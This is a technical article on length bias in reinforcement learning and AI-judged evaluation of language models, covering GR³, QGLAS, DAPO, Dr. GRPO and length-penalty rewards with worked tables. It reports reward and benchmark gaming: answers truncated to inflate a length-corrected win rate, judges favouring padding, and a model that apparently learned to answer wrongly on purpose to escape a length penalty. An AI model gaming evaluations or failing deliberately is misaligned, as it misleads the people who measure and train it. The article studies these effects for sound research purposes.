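The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 41 points to 10. Across 38 models, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

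The correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Discouraging large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

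### When a short, poor answer beats a long, good one

Correcting the test doesn't stop a model from learning to write too much during training. Subtracting a length penalty from the training reward can let a short, poor answer outscore a longer, better one. On a mathematics problem, the developer can avoid this by penalising length only when the answer is correct. An essay's score could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is no clear point at which to apply the penalty.

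Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt. The table gives each answer's advantage under four rules, calculated as its reward minus the group's average:

| Answer | Tokens | Quality | Quality only | Minus 0.0005 per token | GR³ | QGLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,600 | 0.90 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| B | 800 | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| C | 600 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.003 | −0.05 |
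| D | 200 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.35 |

Subtracting the penalty gives A a reward of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and D a reward of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the worst answer outscores the best. Training also discourages A and encourages C, which was below average in quality.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead of subtracting. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, changes the reward to

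R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

The table uses α = 0.3. A is twice the average length of 800 tokens, so its reward is 0.90 / 1.6 = 0.56, while D's is 0.30 / 1.075 = 0.28. An answer with zero quality scores zero at any length, and the penalty takes less from a low-quality answer than from a high-quality one of the same length. A worse answer can still win by being shorter, but α limits how much it can gain from brevity. To choose α, Li and colleagues look for the largest value at which an answer with the group's best quality and average length would almost always have an advantage of at least zero.

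When Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, was trained for chat, ordinary GRPO raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test with an AI judge, from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average answer from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR³ reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. This version of Arena-Hard did not correct for length, so GR³ gained no points for its shorter answers. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1.

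In these chat experiments, α was only 0.00133, compared with 0.33 for mathematics. At 0.00133, an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. Such a small penalty probably matters only when the answers are nearly tied on quality, because GRPO then magnifies it by dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards.

Answer C shows a weakness of GR³. The answer's quality was below average, but its short length gave it a slightly positive advantage, so training would encourage it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals by applying GR³ to stored answers. With graded quality scores, 11.7% of advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% for the same scores converted to pass or fail.

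Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates advantages from quality alone and only then considers length:

new advantage = quality advantage + λ · h

Here h is zero unless the answer has a positive quality advantage and is shorter than the average length of all answers with a positive advantage. It grows as the answer gets shorter and reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is half that average length. In the example, A and B average 1,200 tokens. B is a third shorter than that, so its h is two thirds. The method sets λ separately for each group, making it larger when the good answers are close in quality relative to the spread of the whole group. With the settings from the main experiments, λ is 0.195 here, so B gets a bonus of 0.13. That puts B ahead of A, which is only slightly better in quality and twice as long. C and D get no bonus for being short,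 and no advantage can change sign.

Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS and GR³ on instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing. When both methods made Qwen3-4B's responses about a third shorter than they were after training on quality alone, QGLAS kept 102% of the average quality gain and GR³ kept 75.5%. For the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 98.4% and 70.2%. QGLAS also outperformed GR³ when the researchers corrected the judge for length and when they used a different judge.

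The sign reversals explain only part of the gap between GR³ and QGLAS. Setting every reversed advantage to zero raised the share that GR³ kept to 86.8%, which closed slightly less than half of the gap. Most of Qwen3-4B's original gain also came from creative writing, so its average is weak evidence about the other tasks. Weng and colleagues also didn't run GR³ as Li and colleagues had for chat. They used α between 0.1 and 0.6 and didn't divide by the standard deviation, although every value of α they tried passed the GR³ calibration test.

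### When the longer answer deserves to win

All of these methods could remove too much, because a longer answer may contain more that the reader needs. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models answered questions with or without a stored note that the user preferred short answers. The note cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical items its answers included fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of optional items fell more, from 45% to 23%.

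People seem to notice such losses. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had people and an AI judge compare concise GPT-4 answers with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers. People preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the judge 16.0%, but the length-corrected win rate was 35.2%, further from human opinion. When the reference answers were of similar length, people chose the concise answers 29.6% of the time and the judge 28.4%. Matching the lengths removes both the bias and any credit for extra content, so we can't tell from this result which one caused the original preference for the reference answers.

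A better test changes the amount of text and the amount of content separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this by comparing some answers with versions padded with filler, and complete answers with truncated ones. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer, which is reasonable, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down the filler, while the other three judges favoured it, which is a bias.

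*One Bias After Another* (2026) similarly tests reward models by making correct answers to school mathematics questions wordier. An older reward model scored the wordier versions higher, but state-of-the-art ones sometimes scored them lower. The 2023 findings may therefore no longer describe how reward models score plain padding. But the problem persists, since chat answers doubled in length when Li and colleagues trained against a reward model from 2025.

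The size of the length bias in AI judges also depends on the task and the measure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and found almost no preference for length, though it warns against generalising from one measure. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, although the average difference was only about 14 words. When the models had to keep to a word limit, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the preference that disappeared may have been justified, because 14 extra words can hold another fact.

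In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. The researchers regenerated the outputs so that the better one was shorter and asked the same people to judge again. But an output written to a different word count may also differ in substance, so even this direct experiment can't fully separate the effect of length from that of substance.

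## The DAPO training recipe: growth caused by the loss, and a penalty near the limit

When a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the reward does not favor long responses. Responses can still grow during training, partly because of the formula that turns rewards into model updates. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed that formula and added a penalty only for responses near the maximum length. Open-source training libraries now offer both changes.

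### Dividing by length

For a group of G rollouts, GRPO minimises

loss = −(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ rᵢₜ · Aᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. The ratio rᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout, so it starts at 1. The full formula also limits the effect of large changes in this ratio and may include a KL term. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout, then over the rollouts, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ/Tᵢ before the division by G.

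This is why the longer wrong answer to 8x + 9 = 23 got a weaker penalty per token. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, training lowers the probability of each token with a weight of 0.001 in the first and 0.0001 in the second. A useless habit that appears in both, such as rechecking a finished sum, gets a tenth of the penalty per token in the longer answer.

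The effect is reversed for correct answers, since each token of a short correct answer gets a bigger push upward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy makes responses shorter and low accuracy makes them longer, and that these effects usually come close to balancing under GRPO, so the bias matters little. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, short rollouts were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, so dividing by length pushed the model toward shorter outputs that listed fewer objects.

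In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues tested the bias by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with and without the bias. Responses lengthened in both runs as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed, while the corrected version limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. The correction also removed a second term, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length bias alone. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate evidence from a simpler training method with a similar bias, in which training on right and wrong answers produced longer output than training on right answers only.

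The bias is also older than GRPO. GRPO derives from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence is packed to the same length and the divisor is therefore constant. Researchers who saw responses grow under PPO therefore couldn't rule out this bias as the cause.

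### Two corrections

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by Tᵢ, so every token with the same advantage gets the same weight. It also stops dividing advantages by their standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

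DAPO's token-level loss adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens:

loss = −(1 / Σᵢ Tᵢ) · Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ · Aᵢ

ByteDance's researchers noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO barely discouraged. They also worried that the model was learning too little from good long responses.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO give tokens the same relative weights within a group, but not across groups. If the rollouts for one question total 16,000 tokens and those for another total 160,000, DAPO's formula gives each token in the second group a tenth of the weight of a token in the first, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally. So under DAPO, a long failure still gets a weak penalty per token if every attempt at the question is long. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL training library, describes an implementation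 that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so this difference remains only between batches. DAPO also keeps the division by the standard deviation.

Weighting tokens equally has a cost. The table shows how much of an update's total weight comes from each of four responses:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | GRPO | DAPO or Dr. GRPO | Balanced Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
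| Right | 2,000 | +1 | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Right | 3,000 | +1 | 25% | 18.75% | 30% |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | 25% | 6.25% | 4.5% |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −1 | 25% | 62.5% | 45.5% |

With equal token weights, one long failure accounts for most of the update, and the wrong answers together outweigh the right ones by more than two to one. Liu and colleagues would regard this as correct. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an unbiased estimate of how to raise the expected reward has to count every token in full. But an unbiased estimate can still be noisy in a small group. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Balanced Aggregation* that equal token weights often made training less stable. They instead average over the tokens of the right answers and the wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set.

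Which of the two older rules did better varied across their tests. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO's mathematics problems, final accuracy across six benchmarks was 44.8% with GRPO's averaging, 43.6% with the token-level loss and 47.0% with Balanced Aggregation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and another set of problems, accuracy was 31.7% with GRPO's averaging, 32.9% with the token-level loss and 33.2% with Balanced Aggregation.

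Studies also disagree about the effect on length. ByteDance's researchers reported that the token-level loss curbed an unhealthy rise in length. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reported consistently longer responses with it than with GRPO, and no reliable gain in accuracy. Both results are plausible, because the token-level loss gives all long responses more weight in training. It should therefore shorten output when most long responses are wrong and lengthen it when most are right.

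### The noise from truncated responses

Every training run has a maximum response length. A response that reaches it is cut off, so the scorer can't find a final answer and usually counts the response as a failure. In DAPO, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a sound solution that needs 100 tokens more than the limit gets −1, while a nearly identical one that finishes just within the limit earns 1. The two responses may share thousands of tokens of good reasoning, which training makes more likely because of one response and less likely because of the other. ByteDance's researchers call this reward noise.

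The bad score does teach the model to finish. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of only 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of responses hit the limit at first, but the proportion soon fell and stayed low. Some developers use such tight limits to shorten reasoning on purpose, but DAPO was meant to keep long reasoning and remove the noise.

DAPO's first remedy, overlong filtering, sets the loss from truncated responses to zero, so the model learns nothing from them. ByteDance's researchers found that this made training much more stable and improved accuracy.

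The second remedy, the soft overlong punishment, replaces the sudden drop at the limit with a slope. It adds the following to the reward of a response of length L:

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is above 20,480

A response of 18,432 tokens gets a length penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. Its total reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it is correct and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 if it is wrong. The third case never arises with these settings, because generation stops at 20,480 tokens, where the second case already gives −1.

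In the terms used for simpler penalties, λ is zero for the first 16,384 tokens and about 0.00024 for each token after that. This design avoids the worst fault of a penalty on every token, which is that a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. With DAPO, a correct answer never scores below 0 and a wrong one never scores above −1. DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is correct, where dividing by the standard deviation would magnify even a small penalty.

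The length penalty does little to reduce ordinary overthinking. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, puts DAPO's typical response length late in training at around 5,000 tokens. A response of that length would not be penalized even if three quarters of it were padding.

### What each change added

ByteDance's researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and tested it on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at the whole set. They added the changes one at a time:

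| Configuration | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Clip-Higher lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens faster, which keeps the model's responses varied. Dynamic sampling replaces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, because they provide no training signal when the reward depends only on correctness. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought the same base model to a score of 47 with twice as many training steps.

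The three changes that deal with length account for 10 of the 20 points, but each gain depends on what the recipe already contained. If filtering and the punishment both reduce the noise from truncated responses, whichever is added first will seem more important. ByteDance's researchers also thought the token-level loss mattered more than its one-point gain suggests, because it made training more stable.

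Later runs support this caution. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the open-source library on which ByteDance's researchers built DAPO, lists three reproductions, which scored 44% without the token-level loss or dynamic sampling, 50% with the token-level loss added, and 52% with both. On these figures, the token-level loss adds 6 points and dynamic sampling 2, almost the reverse of the original result. The 44% run used different hardware and an older software version, so part of the 6-point gain may not come from the loss. According to the same page, most of the original experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering, so the final score of 50 doesn't include the first change on the list.

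### The objection to ignoring truncated responses

kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post from 2026, argues that developers shouldn't use overlong filtering at all. A model whose endless responses never count against it has no reason to stop writing them, and nobody filters them out once people are using the model. Hard problems also tend to need more tokens, so the filter removes more of the training signal from them. On this view, it's a mistake to treat filtering and the soft punishment as interchangeable, because the punishment discourages long responses and the filter only stops counting them.

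Using the punishment and the filter together can create a bad incentive. A wrong answer that ends at 20,400 tokens scores about −1.98, while a response cut off at the limit has no effect on the loss. kalomaze concedes that the punishment might make truncation so rare that the filter hardly ever applies, but points out that many public versions of DAPO leave out the punishment.

The clearest experiment is in *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. It used PPO, which calculates advantages with a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, instead of a group average. *EasyPPO* compared three ways of handling truncated responses. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When it removed truncated responses from the training of both the model and the critic, the average reward among finished responses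 rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%. Removing them from the model's updates but keeping them in the critic's gave the best results, although truncation still spiked near step 160.

Zhou and colleagues explain the middle result with a short derivation. If the critic sees only finished responses, it learns to predict the average reward of a response given that it finishes, and training then maximises

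E[reward | the response finishes]

instead of E[reward]. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its responses with an average reward of 0.5, and another finishes 10% with an average of 0.8. If unfinished responses earn nothing, the first model earns 0.45 overall and the second only 0.08, yet the filtered objective prefers the second. Keeping truncated responses in the critic's training lowers its predictions. Finished responses then tend to score better than predicted, so training encourages the model to finish.

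The same reasoning should apply to a group average in GRPO. Take four rollouts with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the last one truncated. DAPO filters out the truncated response after calculating the advantages, so the three finished responses keep advantages of +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1, a net push toward finishing. Filtering it out first would give advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, which add up to zero. kalomaze criticises DAPO for including truncated responses in the average and then ignoring them, but doing so seems to preserve some of the pressure to finish.

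The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that fits this account. When Skywork's researchers removed truncated responses before calculating advantages, accuracy over all training responses fell while accuracy among the finished ones kept rising. They chose not to remove truncated responses in the end, because doing so brought no benefit later in training, when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

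Whether the noise or the lost pressure matters more seems to depend on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. When tested with 32,000 tokens, the model trained without filtering was more concise and still did better, particularly on programming. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering made responses longer at a limit of 20,000 tokens but shorter at 8,000. It also found that filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that were stuck repeating themselves.

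Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried a compromise for programming problems. Their filter can ignore a truncated response only if it isn't known to be wrong and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. It ignores each eligible response with a set probability. More filtering made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit, and ignoring 30% of eligible responses produced about as much growth as ignoring every truncated one. With full filtering, accuracy also peaked early and then fell rapidly. Selective filtering ended with higher accuracy than full filtering or no filtering.

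### Recipes in 2026

The main libraries have largely abandoned GRPO's original averaging. As of mid-2026, Hugging Face's TRL uses DAPO's loss by default, and its documentation marks the original as "not recommended" because of length bias. verl also uses the token-level loss by default and suggests the original only for reproducing older results. Both libraries also support Dr. GRPO, and *Falcon Perception-HD* uses that method's constant. Defaults are only a rough guide to what developers do, and we can infer little from them about the largest companies' private recipes.

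There is less agreement about how to handle truncated responses. TRL leaves filtering off by default, though its documentation cites DAPO for the view that filtering is good practice. verl advises watching the truncation rate, since a rate above 10% often means the limit is too low. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* includes the soft punishment with DAPO's original settings, which penalize responses that run into the last 4,096 of 20,480 tokens.

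Research recipes vary more. Zhou and colleagues cite Nemotron-Cascade as a recent model whose developers filtered out truncated responses during one stage of training. *PAEC* counts them as failures. *Cliff* (2026) penalises a solution from its first mistake onward. If a response exceeds the limit, the method places that mistake at the first token, so the whole response counts as wrong. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a sloping penalty to agents, starting much earlier, at 2,000 tokens per turn. The penalty subtracts at most 0.3 from the reward and applies only to successful attempts, so failed attempts get no credit for being short.

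## Rewarding the shorter of several correct answers

DAPO's length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't discourage a correct answer that takes 6,000 tokens when 2,000 would do. Comparing a model's correct rollouts on the same problem can show that a shorter solution was possible, and training can then give the shortest one the largest reward. Arora and Zanette (2025) built a simple reward on this idea in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, and many later methods change one part of that reward.

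### The reward

Each response earns

correct · (1 − α · σ(z))

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The response's standardised length, z, is calculated by subtracting the average length of the correct rollouts for the same prompt from the response's length, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rollouts' lengths. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Its value is 0.5 for a correct answer of average length, lower for a shorter one and higher for a longer one.

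Suppose a model answers a prompt four times. Three answers are correct, with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong. The correct answers have an average length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,633, so their z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With α = 0.4, the rewards are:

| Tokens | Answer | σ(z) | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | right | 0.23 | 0.91 | +0.41 |
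| 4,000 | right | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
| 6,000 | right | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| 1,000 | wrong | – | 0 | −0.80 |

The advantage here is a response's reward minus the average reward of the other three. Unlike GRPO's advantage, it is not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The wrong answer is the shortest of the four, but its reward is zero at any length. A correct answer always earns more than 1 − α, which is 0.6 here, however long it is. On hard problems, a fixed penalty per token creates an incentive to guess, and this rule removes it. A full attempt that succeeds 60% of the time earns more than 0.36 on average, while a quick guess that succeeds 2% of the time earns at most 0.02.

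Standardising the lengths also adjusts the penalty per token to the problem. If the correct answers had 200, 400 and 600 tokens, they would earn the same three rewards, so each extra token would reduce the reward ten times as much as in the example. This suits an easy problem. But training also keeps favouring shorter answers however short they become, because the shortest still earns more than the others.

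### Savings on easy and hard problems

Arora and Zanette trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They used about 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The training took only 100 steps and about 20 hours.

At α = 0.1, the 7B model's average response on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy dropped by one percentage point. At α = 0.2, its average response on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy dropped by two points. AIME has only 30 questions, and the model attempted each one ten times. Two points are therefore six attempts out of 300, and the true loss could easily be larger or smaller.

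The penalty caused only part of this shortening. Responses to MATH500 and AIME also got shorter in a run without the penalty (α = 0), perhaps because these models had never been through reinforcement learning or because the training problems were too easy. Compared with that run, the model trained with α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The penalty therefore shortened responses most where long reasoning was least needed, although no problems were labelled as easy or hard during training.

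Two simpler methods did worse. One trained the model to imitate its shortest correct solutions, and the other trained it to prefer them to its longest. Both appeared to give a poorer trade-off than cutting off the unmodified model's responses at a length limit. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, lowered accuracy more than the others, and Arora and Zanette suspect that length fell too quickly for the model to adapt. A post on the forum LessWrong, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, disagrees with their findings on how the method affects faithfulness.

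### What the accuracy proof assumes

Arora and Zanette prove that a model that maximises their reward is just as accurate as one that maximises accuracy alone. The proof assumes that, for each prompt, the model chooses from a fixed list of responses and can give them any probabilities, regardless of what it does on other prompts. It also assumes that every list contains at least one correct response.

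Every correct response earns more than zero and every wrong one earns zero, so the best model is 100% accurate, as is a model trained only to be right.

Real models don't meet these conditions. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so shortening its answers to one problem changes its answers to others. It also can't guarantee a correct answer to a problem that it solves only some of the time. Suppose a brief approach works 75% of the time and a long one 90%. If a correct answer earns 0.91 with the brief approach and 0.69 with the long one, as in the table, the average rewards are 0.68 and 0.62. A less reliable approach can therefore earn more on average because its correct answers are shorter, even though wrong answers gain nothing by being short.

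### The normalisation trap

When every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty coefficient, so a weak length penalty has the same effect as a strong one. Arora and Zanette omitted this division for that reason.

If the wrong answer is removed from the group, leaving the same three correct ones, the shortest gets an advantage of +0.16 at α = 0.4 and +0.02 at α = 0.05 without division by the standard deviation. A penalty one eighth as strong therefore has one eighth of the effect. With GRPO's formula, which includes the division, the shortest gets +1.22 in both cases.

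Arora and Zanette derive the size of the effect for a larger group. If every answer is correct, all the rewards lie between 1 − α and 1. Suppose they are spread evenly over that range. Their mean is then 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer, with a reward of 1, gets an advantage of

(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = (α/2) · (√12/α) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The result doesn't depend on α. It is larger than the +1 advantage that a correct answer gets without a length penalty when half the group is correct. Training can therefore reinforce brevity on an easy problem more strongly than correctness on a harder one.

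A single wrong answer largely removes the effect, because the gap between right and wrong then accounts for most of the standard deviation. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how often the model gets every rollout right. If it solves a problem 93% of the time, all eight rollouts will be right in 56% of groups. As the model improves, more groups are entirely correct and the pressure to be brief increases, even with α fixed. When Arora and Zanette added division by the standard deviation to their own training, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

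This problem may also explain some poor results for Arora and Zanette's reward in other researchers' comparisons. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tested it on the 1.5B model with GRPO. Responses averaged 10,177 tokens before training, and 2,798, 3,402, 3,085 and 2,629 tokens after training with α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. Raising α eightfold therefore had little consistent effect on length, whereas in Arora and Zanette's experiments a higher α reliably gave shorter responses. If Liu and colleagues kept GRPO's division, the derivation predicts this result. They attribute the reward's weaker accuracy instead to comparing answers within a group, which they say encourages overly short ones.

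Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that the results of such training can vary widely with the random seed. They used GRPO with the division and gave a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, started with 88.8% accuracy on MATH500 and an average of 5,553 tokens. They trained it twice, changing only the seed. After 1,200 steps, one run had 84.4% accuracy with an average of 2,255 tokens, and the other had fallen to 59.6% with 591.

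In three more runs, Lee and colleagues extended the length term to wrong answers, and all three collapsed, even with a weight of 0.01. They conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. However, one of the two runs without that term also collapsed, which weakens the evidence. The formula they print also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires.

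The same problem can occur with rewards unrelated to length. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward for making accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, only this extra reward differed between attempts, and the division magnified the differences. Varying the extra reward's weight over a tenfold range had no clear effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight.

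Leaving out the division can also cause trouble when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and never without it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing helps when differences in reward are reliable and hurts when they are small and noisy. Differences in length fit neither case well, because they are measured exactly but matter much less among correct answers than the division implies.

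### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

Most later methods use the model's success rate on a problem as a guide to how hard the problem is. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, put it directly into the price. Their adaptive length penalty (ALP) gives each response a reward of

correct − β · length · max(share of rollouts that are correct, 1/K)

where K is the number of rollouts and β is the penalty coefficient. With eight rollouts, each token costs the full price on a problem that the model always solves, a quarter of it on one that it solves twice, and an eighth on one that it never solves.

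ALP cut the responses of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by about half without a significant loss of accuracy. The trained model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of a mixed set of problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training. Arora and Zanette's model had a ratio of 4.57, so standardising length within each group already achieves much of this increase. The two models had different training data, however, and all these tests cut responses off at 4,096 tokens.

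The main experiments used a β of 0.0000001, so the penalty for 5,000 tokens was at most 0.0005 of the reward for a correct answer. A penalty that small can hardly matter unless something magnifies it. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO, so ALP probably relies on the magnifying effect that Arora and Zanette avoided. In that case, the penalty mostly acts on easy problems, because those are the ones where every answer in a group is correct, and the success rate in the formula contributes little. The penalty would also act on problems that the model never solves, where it would favour the shortest wrong answer.

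Liu and colleagues' method, LASER-D, sets a target length instead of penalizing each token. Only correct answers within the target earn a bonus of 0.5. Easy, medium and hard problems have separate targets. A problem is easy if the model succeeds in more than two thirds of its attempts, medium if it succeeds in between one and two thirds, and hard if it succeeds in fewer than one third.

Every 20 steps or so, the method resets the targets using a small sample of problems. Each target is the shortest limit expected to allow at least one correct answer. With eight rollouts, an easy problem has at least six correct answers, so a limit that fits one sixth of the responses is enough. A hard problem may have only one correct answer, so the limit has to fit all the responses. The targets are therefore tight for easy problems and very loose for hard ones.

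LASER-D reduced the 7B model's average response length on AIME 2024 from 13,414 tokens to 5,379, while accuracy rose from 53.1% to 58.3%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from reinforcement learning itself, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained at full length with no penalty. On a 32B model, a close variant cut tokens by 38% across four tests and lowered average accuracy by about one point.

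### Waiting until the model can solve the problem

A penalty can also hurt accuracy if it starts too early, when the model still needs long attempts to discover what works. Arora and Zanette applied their reward to models that had already been trained to reason. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same reward from the start of reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, and accuracy reached only 68%, compared with 79% without a penalty.

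Yuan and colleagues instead use a "lazy" penalty adapted from the length reward for Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 model. It applies only to correct answers that are more than 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct one, and it switches off whenever the current batch's accuracy falls more than five points below the best so far. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose to 93%, and the average response during training fell from 1,477 tokens to 889. Shorter responses make training cheaper because generating rollouts accounts for much of the cost of reinforcement learning.

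*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method from the phone and electronics company Xiaomi, which penalizes length on a problem only if all eight rollouts are correct. Responses up to the median length keep their full reward of 1. Beyond the median, the penalty rises linearly, reaching 1 for the longest response.

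Trained this way, the 7B model MiMo wrote responses that were 18.8% shorter on average after 170 steps, with a loss of only 0.3 points of accuracy. By step 385 they were 37.5% shorter, but the loss had grown to 2.7 points, so the second half of the reduction lowered accuracy far more than the first. Training on mathematics alone also shortened the model's answers to a set of programming problems by about a third, and accuracy on them rose by 3.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to the roughly 18% of programs that had previously exceeded the token limit and now fit within it.

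When Li and colleagues kept the penalty on for longer, accuracy eventually collapsed in every experiment, and the model gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning. They think it had learned to fail on purpose, because a group with a wrong answer escapes the penalty. Their formula only partly supports this, since a correct answer always earns at least zero, which is all a wrong one earns. A simpler possibility is that the penalty kept pushing for shorter answers because its target, the median length, falls as responses get shorter. Half of the answers to an easy problem would then always count as too long, and the pressure would continue until the model could no longer solve it. Once every rollout is wrong, the group provides no signal that could restore the reasoning.

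Their remedy is to stop compression early and then train for accuracy alone. In a larger model, 15 steps of compression shortened responses by 21%, but after 145 steps of accuracy training the reduction was only 10%. After a second round, accuracy was more than one point higher than at the start, but responses were only 3% shorter.

### Comparing correct answers only with one another

Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers can weaken how strongly training favors correct answers over wrong ones. In the example, correct answers earn 0.80 on average instead of 1, so the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is a fifth smaller.

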